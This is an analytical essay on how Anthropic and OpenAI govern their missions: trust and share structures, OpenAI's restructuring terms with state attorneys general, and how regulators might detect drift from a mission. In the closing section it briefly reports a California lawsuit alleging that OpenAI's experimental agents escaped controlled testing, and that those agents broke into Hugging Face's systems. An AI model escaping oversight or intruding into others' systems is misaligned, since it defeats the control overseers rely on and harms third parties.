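Anthropic's founders decided early on that PBC status wasn't enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the form gives directors the "legal latitude" to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. Shareholders still elect directors and can remove or sue them.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, and issued it a special class of stock, Class T. The stock has no economic rights, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. The trust began with the right to fill one of five board seats and was due to elect a majority within four years.

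Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who worked on the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain the rest of that design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions and can ask for any information they reasonably need. The company can refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

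*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they can't dismiss the chief executive directly. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the board to hold it back and later replace directors who ignored them, but the model might already be in use by then.

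It's also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. Most private trusts have beneficiaries who can sue, but this one exists for a purpose and has none. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift* finds this odd, because the trust is meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would have little reason to sue them for allowing a dangerous and profitable product.

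### The trustees and the directors they chose

The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. By mid-2026 only Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, remained from the original five, according to a forum comment by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. The other trustees Kingston listed were the foreign policy specialist Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve for eight years.

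*Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a later HeadTopics account of the share listing, refers to five trustees. Anthropic may have filled two vacancies since the summer, or five may be the total number of seats, including vacant ones.

Kingston worried that the trust had lost its expertise in keeping AI systems under control. A trustee who has to judge whether directors are handling a technical risk badly would benefit from having studied that risk. Bernanke's expertise in economics is also relevant, and Anthropic said when it announced his appointment that he would advise on its economic research. He has also endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so he presumably takes the danger seriously.

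The trust was slow to gain its majority on the board. *Amoral Drift* calculated from Anthropic's fundraising that the trust would have the right to elect most of the directors by 2025 at the latest. Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors had become a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Five weeks later another director, Jay Kreps, stepped down. By Kingston's count, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders.

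### What changed for the share listing

Anthropic reorganised its stock before it went public. It now has five classes, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
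| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing Class T directors | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Formally, the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three. But HeadTopics reports that for one of its four seats, the trust nominates a director whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, and that the founders are likely to control that committee. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

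In practice, the trust and the founders each control three seats and have to agree on the seventh. The trustees therefore couldn't be sure of a board majority for dismissing Dario Amodei, who is the chief executive and Daniela's brother.

The founders vote their Class F share as a group. Popular AI explains that if most of them can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A shareholders. The share will expire once enough founders have left, and the trust will then have the most power on the board. The newsletter writer thezvi, who reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company for a long time before that happens.

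The rules for overriding the trust also seem to have changed. In 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without its consent, and the size required grew over time. NPR now reports that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders.

This protects the trust well against outside investors, since a single founder can save it by refusing, but much less against the company's leadership. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". thezvi also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

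According to thezvi, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who plan to keep all their money have little say. That should help, although an employee who has promised $50 million to a good cause also has a reason to want the share price to rise.

### Drift and the freedom to resist it

Anthropic's founders designed most of these arrangements to resist investors, whom economists have long seen as the main cause of mission drift. *Amoral Drift* takes its title from a theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about public companies whose shareholders care about more than money.

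In their theory, a bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company and plans to make it more profitable by running it in a "dirty" way. A shareholder might gain $1,000 by selling to the bidder but be willing to pay $5,000 to keep the company clean. If her shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth only half a cent to her, so she sells, as do many others like her. Directors who expect this adopt the dirty policy themselves so that nobody can outbid them.

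The Harvard chapter argues that AI companies have guarded against ordinary shareholders when the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold a share of future profits and whom the company can't do without. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can sell or complain, they can deprive the company of its research team or its computers. The chapter attributes the defeat of OpenAI's board in November 2023 to this power. Employees had a lot of money at stake, since a sale of their shares that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year.

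The explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on one episode, and the chapter presents its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation. Employees can also threaten to leave because they think their company has become reckless, so their power can help or harm the mission depending on what they want.

Anthropic's employees have a lot to lose. NPR puts their combined equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 staff, though individual holdings must vary enormously. The founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, but that would still leave each of them with more than $4 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's. Neither company has general voting rights, but a rule about share classes can't do much about Anthropic's dependence on them.

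Others see the form's looseness as its main advantage. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told HeadTopics that it lets companies that are sincere about their missions pursue them "without fear of being sued". *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a PBC would have had a legal reason to refuse.

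*Amoral Drift* notes other scholars' objection that the public benefit corporation form is nearly redundant. Courts already defer to directors of ordinary corporations who make careful decisions without conflicts of interest, so those directors can usually spend money on safety without fear of losing a lawsuit. That seems right for everyday decisions. The form matters much more when someone offers to buy the company, which is the situation Hart and Zingales worried about.

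Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general votes, so a hostile buyer has little chance even without PBC status. That status mostly adds protection from lawsuits if the company gives up revenue for the public's sake. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

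Both sides of this debate can be right because they have different directors in mind. The form helps directors who already want to put the mission first and need legal cover to do it, but it does very little to make reluctant directors do the same. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, made a related complaint about Anthropic in HeadTopics: he liked the idea that a PBC could favour safety over growth, but objected that leaving power with seven founders prevents the public from holding them to account through shareholder activism.

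The Harvard chapter suggests that a company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. The company could also sell bonds that it would have to repay only if it abandoned its mission, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise demand stock. But AI companies need a great deal of money, and the bonds would need buyers willing to lose money for a good cause. Safety-linked awards typically pay out after three years, while the worst effects of a researcher's work might not appear for decades.

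## On what terms was OpenAI allowed to restructure?

OpenAI first planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to reconsider, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan, in which the nonprofit chooses the company's directors and can halt the release of a dangerous model. The nonprofit, which used to manage the whole business, now has the final say mainly on safety and security. When the deal closed, nearly all the people who exercised its powers also sat on the company's board.

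### The plan to end nonprofit control

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to restructure, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. OpenAI (2024) published its plan on 27 December. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), which would have ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would get shares in the PBC at a value set by independent advisers, and would hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

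OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was the cost of computing power. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors wanted conventional shares in return for money on that scale.

OpenAI also complained that its board couldn't directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. But its leaders had set up the 2019 structure to put the mission ahead of investors, so this limit was intended. Another complaint was that the nonprofit couldn't easily do more than control the business. OpenAI's plan would have given the nonprofit plenty of money for other work but taken away that control.

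### Scholars, former staff and California nonprofits object

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI hadn't explained who would hold the votes. He also worried that having a rich nonprofit alongside it would leave the public benefit corporation too free to become a "normal company".

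The open letter Not for Private Gain made the fullest legal case against giving up nonprofit control in April 2025. Its signatories argued that no amount of money could advance the nonprofit's purpose as much as control over one of the world's leading AI companies. A charity with billions of dollars can pay for medical research but can't stop a company it doesn't control from releasing a dangerous model. Giving up control would therefore threaten the charitable purpose itself, and under the test in Oberly v. Kirby, the nonprofit would have no power to do so even if independent directors approved.

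The signatories also warned the two attorneys general that they would lose their authority over the business without nonprofit control. In their letter, the signatories asked why safeguards that Altman had recommended to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles a year later.

The California nonprofits that petitioned their attorney general that month wanted a more drastic remedy. Their coalition had more than 50 groups, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. They asked for an order stopping the restructuring, a proper valuation of the charitable assets, and the transfer of those assets to charities "fully independent of OpenAI".

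The letter's signatories wanted the existing charity to keep control of the company, whereas the petitioners had given up on that charity. Independent charities would probably spend OpenAI's wealth with fewer conflicts of interest. But if they received money instead of the controlling interest, no one with a charitable duty would direct the company.

### OpenAI keeps the nonprofit in control

On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Board chair Bret Taylor credited conversations with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. OpenAI kept most of its December plan, under which the business would become a PBC, the nonprofit would become a large shareholder, and the caps on investors' profits would be removed. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI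 companies".

In theory, a future board could again dismiss the company's leaders for straying from the mission, as the board did in November 2023. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described this as extremely unlikely because Altman now had much more control over the nonprofit's board.

Not For Private Gain (2025) sent the attorneys general a second letter a week later, arguing that "control" could now mean much less than before. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business through a company it wholly owned, so its board could directly order the business to stop a project. A shareholder in a corporation can usually only elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental changes. The letter quotes a 2005 Delaware Supreme Court decision describing shareholders' control as often "latent and indirect".

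Replacing the directors might not help either, because a PBC's directors must by default balance the mission against profit. If they released a risky model because delay would cost shareholders too much, the nonprofit could dismiss them, but their successors would have the same duty and might make the same decision. The letter therefore asked for a certificate of incorporation that put the mission first in everything, and for either stronger powers for the nonprofit or another way to enforce the mission.

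OpenAI's lawyers replied to the California petition on 15 May, after the change of plan. They told the attorney general that GPT-3 had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released only two years earlier. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI said many potential investors had turned down its recent funding rounds because of its structure. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, a few companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

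Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, had questioned whether OpenAI needed to restructure. He argued that a cap on returns of 100 times the original investment didn't really limit how much the company could raise. OpenAI's recent backers had made their money conditional on a new structure, which is evidence against his argument. But it shows only that they preferred a new structure when one was possible, and nobody knows how many would have refused to invest if the attorneys general had ruled it out.

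The lawyers also denied that OpenAI was "converting" a charity. The nonprofit would have sole power to appoint directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". They said Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit in February 2025 was irrelevant to the value of its assets because the nonprofit wasn't selling control.

### The bargaining before October

The consumer group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject the revised plan announced in May as well. It argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever control the nonprofit formally had.

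In September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. In the letter, quoted in Obsolete, they called the deaths unacceptable and said that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". They could raise the safety of a consumer product in a negotiation about corporate structure because they treated it as part of the mission. The final terms commit OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, but don't name specific measures.

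OpenAI had some bargaining power. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it couldn't restructure. Altman later wrote that he had assured California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI wouldn't threaten to leave if Bonta sued. Microsoft could also block the deal, and approved it in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

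OpenAI formally notified California of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office on 27 October, and Jennings issued a conditional Statement of No Objection the next day. A spokesperson for Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*) that Delaware rarely intervenes at this level, and that its interventions usually involve nonprofit hospitals.

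Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in the two documents. A later paragraph-by-paragraph comparison (Not For Private Gain, 2026) shows that the documents match closely. The main differences are California's terms about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in the state.

The table compares the structure OpenAI had before, the one it first proposed, and the one the attorneys general accepted.

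| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit, through a company it owns | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, whose members the nonprofit appoints |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes, in every decision | No, directors balance the two | Yes for safety and security, otherwise directors balance the two |
| What attorneys general can supervise | The business, through the nonprofit that manages it | Almost nothing in the business | How the nonprofit uses its powers, and whether OpenAI keeps to the agreed terms |
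| Independent majority on the board | Yes | No commitment | Yes |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | No commitment | The PBC, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer project | In the business's operating agreement, through the Charter | No commitment | In the Charter, which the PBC must publish and use as its principles |
| Limits on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | None |

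### The Class N shares

The Foundation's power over the company's board comes from OpenAI Group's Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. This stock is separate from the Foundation's 26 percent economic stake, so the company can issue new ordinary shares without reducing the Foundation's right to appoint every director.

Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, Class N also gives the Foundation a veto over several major changes. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to alter the mission in its certificate, sell the company or a material part of its assets, amend its corporate governance guidelines, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs the Foundation's consent to create new shares that vote in director elections, except for one class of ordinary stock. These vetoes stop the company from giving Class N's powers to someone else while leaving the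 shares in place.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is less secure, because it shares that power with shareholders. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* cites a clause in the company's certificate that lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. They can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

This would be hard at present. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with its 26 percent, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it. Microsoft has 27 percent, so the remaining investors and employees couldn't succeed without it. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15 percent, the support required would fall to about 78 percent of the other shares. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, but a director who knows investors can remove him has a reason to keep them happy.

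Columbia law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, analysed bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), they require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to approve dismissing the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. OpenAI Group had seven non-employee directors when the restructuring closed, so any three of them could have kept Altman in his job. The Foundation could replace directors who refused, but that would be a much more drastic step than a single vote.

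The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares, and the California memorandum leaves it to the Foundation's board to decide when, "if ever", to do so. The Foundation can appoint directors and use its vetoes only while it holds the shares, so giving up the shares would end most of its control.

The directors couldn't lawfully do this just to please investors, because they would still have a duty to the mission. They also have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a certificate amendment that weakens Class N. It's less clear whether surrendering the shares would require notice, though an attorney general could reasonably call that a change of control. Even with notice, the attorney general has no veto. He would have to persuade a judge that the decision threatened the mission, and the directors would presumably say that the company needed the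 money.

Such a change might come with a stock market listing. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that Class N and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

### When only the mission counts

OpenAI Group and the Foundation must have an identical mission, and California's memorandum ties it to the wording in the nonprofit's certificate at the time of the restructuring. This prevents the charity from ending up with a vaguer purpose, such as supporting education, as it might have under the December plan. But the Foundation's directors must put the mission first, while the company's directors generally have to balance it against other interests.

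The company's certificate makes an exception for safety and security issues, on which its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware corporation law allows a certificate to change the board's usual role in this way.

An ordinary PBC's directors could refuse a long safety delay because it would cost shareholders too much. OpenAI Group's directors can't use that reason, but they could still argue that the lost revenue would leave OpenAI with less computing power, so that a less careful rival would reach AGI first. In May, OpenAI's lawyers made much the same argument for the whole restructuring. The rule therefore still lets directors consider competitive pressure if they describe it as a threat to the mission.

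Neither agreement properly defines "safety and security". The California memorandum extends the rule to everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, which is rather circular because that committee reviews safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. The rule clearly covers a decision to release a model before testers have finished. It might not cover lobbying against a safety law, and *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* expresses regret that such lobbying isn't explicitly included. It is harder to tell whether the rule covers advertising to teenagers or contracts with the military. OpenAI hadn't published its own interpretation by September 2026.

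The vagueness might sometimes help an attorney general, who could argue for a broad reading and cite the September 2025 letter, which treated a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users as a safety matter under the mission. But a company that prefers the narrow reading can apply it every day, and an attorney general can challenge this only after finding out about it.

### The committee that can halt a release

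The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so its members have to act for the mission. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee therefore doesn't have to prove that the company broke a rule, and it can act on a danger that nobody anticipated when writing the thresholds.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair when the restructuring closed. He can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives whatever information its directors regularly share, along with any extra material on safety and security. The memorandum doesn't require the committee's other members to stay off the company's board.

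The committee's exact powers are harder to establish. The memorandum refers to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI hasn't published. It also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions, in line with its practice before the restructuring. The contract isn't public either. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether the committee must approve the training of a new model or only its release, or how quickly the company must give it the information it needs.

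California's attorney general is better placed, because OpenAI must send him the contract and any important amendments. The Foundation must also notify him before it materially changes the committee's authority. His office can therefore notice if OpenAI weakens the committee, but these requirements don't let researchers or OpenAI's customers judge whether it was strong enough in the first place.

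### The same people on both boards

The Foundation had nine directors when the restructuring closed, and all of them except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance", and this reason has some merit. The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 said he hadn't been candid with them, and sitting on the company's board should make it easier for directors to learn what its managers are doing. But Kolter's right to attend meetings shows that a Foundation director can get the information without taking responsibility for the company's profits.

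Eight people are directors of both the company and the Foundation, so they supervise themselves. If they approved an aggressive commercial plan as company directors, after balancing profit against the mission, they would then have to decide as Foundation directors whether those who approved it should keep their seats on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

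*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* argues that if those directors become loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint its board will protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft but do little for the mission. The statement cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against Musk's takeover bid. Class N can therefore be useful to OpenAI's management even if the Foundation never uses it to overrule them.

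Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to be off the company's board. California requires this to be a "current" director who serves only on the Foundation's board, while Delaware's announcement requires at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the company's. Recruiting an outside safety expert would satisfy Delaware's wording, but might not satisfy California's if "current" means someone who was on the board when OpenAI signed. Under either wording, two directors out of nine or ten can't outvote the rest.

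Most of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they can't be employees or managers, or have a relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the board itself decides whether a director has such a relationship. Obsolete notes that Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi each run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could gain from its commercial success. Along with Altman, who is an employee, they made up half of the eight directors, so a stricter judge of independence might have found no majority.

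The attorneys general addressed the divided loyalties of directors who sit on both boards with annual training, in which OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach them about their separate duties. This may help directors who are confused about which role they are in, but the problem is mostly that the roles conflict.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was nonetheless better than he had expected. He pointed out that the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. That makes the overlap less dangerous than in an ordinary group of companies. It also leaves two state offices as the main check on the directors, and their lawyers have to discover a bad decision and prove that the directors made it disloyally or carelessly.

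### Help for the Foundation and information for the states

The Foundation needs expertise to supervise an AI company, and it has little money beyond what comes from its stake in that company. The agreements therefore require OpenAI Group to provide staff, research, models and other technology free of charge where the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent.

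On paper, this is one of the strongest terms. The company would have to provide a team of engineers if the Foundation asked for one to examine a new model for the Safety and Security Committee. But access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value, so it would be difficult to publish a secret training method even if publication served humanity. The engineers would also still work for the company whose model they were examining.

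OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. This improves on Delaware's PBC law, which doesn't require public reports, but the agreements don't specify what the report must measure.

Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information beforehand. The attorneys general could already ask questions, and they now have regular meetings in which to do so.

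The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or to moving either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all material facts, and California doesn't treat an incomplete notice as filed. Three weeks is still a short time to analyse a complex transaction and prepare a lawsuit, although the Foundation pays for the experts.

Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines, so if OpenAI broke the terms, the attorney general would probably ask a judge to order compliance. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and it gives members of the public no right to sue.

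Unusually, the only parties to the agreement are the attorney general and the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, even though many of the promises are about what OpenAI Group will do. To enforce those promises, an attorney general might have to sue the Foundation to make it use its powers over the company. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed the agreement on the Foundation's behalf, which suggests that the two weren't very separate.

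### Do the terms strengthen the mission?

Jennings said she had wanted to keep the safety mission ahead of the company's finances, keep the nonprofit in control, and get the nonprofit fair treatment, and she thought the agreement did all three. She told Delaware Public Media (2025) that the agreement's measures were enough to make safety and security OpenAI's first interest. If they failed, she said, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit".

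In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General similarly said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety. Taylor wrote that the changes had made OpenAI better and described the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

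The best argument for these terms is that the surviving protections are now harder to remove. The old rule that the mission came first was in a private operating agreement, which the parties could probably have amended out of public view. The new rule is in a public certificate, and to change it the company needs the approval of the Foundation, which must give California notice first. An attorney general can also sue over a specific broken promise, which is much easier to prove than a general neglect of humanity's interests. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, accepts that the states might in practice supervise OpenAI more closely than before.

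But the new rule covers much less. Before October 2025, the mission came before profit when OpenAI set prices, chose partners or lobbied governments, as well as when it tested models. The nonprofit also had the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have declined to sell it if that was best for humanity. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* calls the nonprofit's loss of this right "poignant" and points out that Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI.

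The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project also has weaker legal force than before. The old operating agreement gave the Charter priority over profit, but OpenAI Group's certificate doesn't include the promise. OpenAI Group still has to use the Charter's principles, and a lawyer in Delaware's attorney general's office described the Charter as one of the key concessions.

The terms are far better than the December 2024 plan, which would have left the attorneys general with almost no authority over the business. They are weaker on paper than the 2019 structure, but that structure gave the nonprofit powers it couldn't use effectively in November 2023. The committee's narrower power to halt a release could be more useful, because halting one release is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive and employees are less likely to threaten to resign over it.

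Legal experts told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove the restructuring would advance its mission. The California memorandum contains no finding that it would. Bonta agreed not to object partly on the basis that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view".

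## How could a regulator tell that a company has left its mission?

A company with a mission as broad as OpenAI's can defend opposite decisions. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back an advanced model because its researchers had raised concerns, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). It could have defended releasing the model just as easily, since Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that sharing power over AI widely will make the future safer because more people can then help society adapt. They compared this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belt laws instead of stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

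A regulator therefore needs more useful questions than whether a decision benefits all of humanity: whether the company kept its specific promises, whether its directors followed a proper process, and whether the results served the purpose. Broken promises are usually the easiest to prove, and bad results are by far the hardest to connect to the mission.

### Promises, process and results

A promise is easy to check if it contains a number, a date or a name. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI bars the chair of the Safety and Security Committee from OpenAI Group's board, so anyone with a list of the directors can check it. Checking other promises requires inside information. *Not for Private Gain* cites a 2024 Fortune report that OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI and, according to Fortune's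 sources, never delivered it. The company's computing records could show whether it kept the promise, if the promise specified what the 20 percent was a share of.

The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project is much harder to enforce, because OpenAI decides which projects share its values and whether any is close to building AGI. The open letter suggested that the attorneys general ask OpenAI whether it considers any rival aligned with its mission. If OpenAI had to answer in advance, it couldn't so easily change its criteria when a rival got close to building AGI.

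Regulators also need to distinguish promises from plans. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it intended to make its research freely available. OpenAI has since abandoned the first plan, but it never promised to stick to it permanently.

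A company's public assurances can be easier for a regulator to use than its mission, because misleading people may break consumer law whatever the mission is. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. To prove this, the state's lawyers have to compare OpenAI's statements with its records, but they don't have to define what benefits humanity.

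The suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

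A company can keep all its promises and still drift from its mission, especially if it made very few. Regulators can then look at how its directors reached their decisions. Board papers should show whether directors received the safety assessment, how long they had to read it, and who had a conflict of interest. Delaware judges already consider these facts when deciding how much to defer to a board.

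On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. A board paper that weighed a model's dangers against the cost of delay to shareholders would therefore be good evidence that they had broken this rule. But the company's lawyers know that too, so minutes that mention only the mission are weak evidence of what the directors considered.

Results are the hardest evidence to judge. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but an accident doesn't prove that a company has left its mission. A company can also be reckless for years without causing an accident.

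Nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had made the opposite decision. Suppose an early release gives 100 million people better medical advice but raises the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by one percentage point. Whether the release was good for humanity depends on how bad the attack would be and whether a rival would soon have released a similar model. People could still disagree about this years later, whether or not the attack happened.

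Bad results are therefore probably most useful as grounds for investigating a company's promises and process. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, three months after the Hugging Face attack.

A company could make its results easier to judge by defining the terms in its mission in advance. An article in Tech Policy Press urged OpenAI to spell out in its new company's certificate of incorporation what makes AGI safe and what it means for AGI to benefit everyone. The attorneys general instead accepted the nonprofit's existing mission.

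### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

OpenAI's tax return for 2024, released in November 2025, shows how much the choice of standard matters. In its previous return, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the new one, it described the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

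Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, wrote in The Conversation that the change was an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. He also argued that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it.

Not every earlier filing included the word "safely", although Fortune (2026) reported that they all did. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording in each year's return.

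| Tax year | How OpenAI changed its description of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Said it wanted to help the world build safe AI technology and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Removed the passage about sharing its plans |
| 2021 | Said its mission was to build general-purpose AI, and that it would itself develop and responsibly deploy safe AI |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
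| 2024 | Replaced the whole description with one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity |

The word "safely" appeared in the returns for only two years, 2022 and 2023. But OpenAI had mentioned safe AI in some form since 2016, and the 2024 description was the first to leave safety out entirely, so Fortune was closer to the truth than the two-year span suggests.

The certificate of incorporation binds the nonprofit, and OpenAI had not changed the mission stated there. The purpose clause of April 2020, which Not for Private Gain quotes, doesn't contain the word "safely". The return for 2024 therefore made OpenAI's description match a legal purpose that was already more than four years old. The 2025 restructuring did not change that purpose.

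The change to the mission description in OpenAI's tax return proves almost nothing about whether OpenAI broke a promise. Willison notes that the description has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. But the IRS would probably accept either version as charitable.

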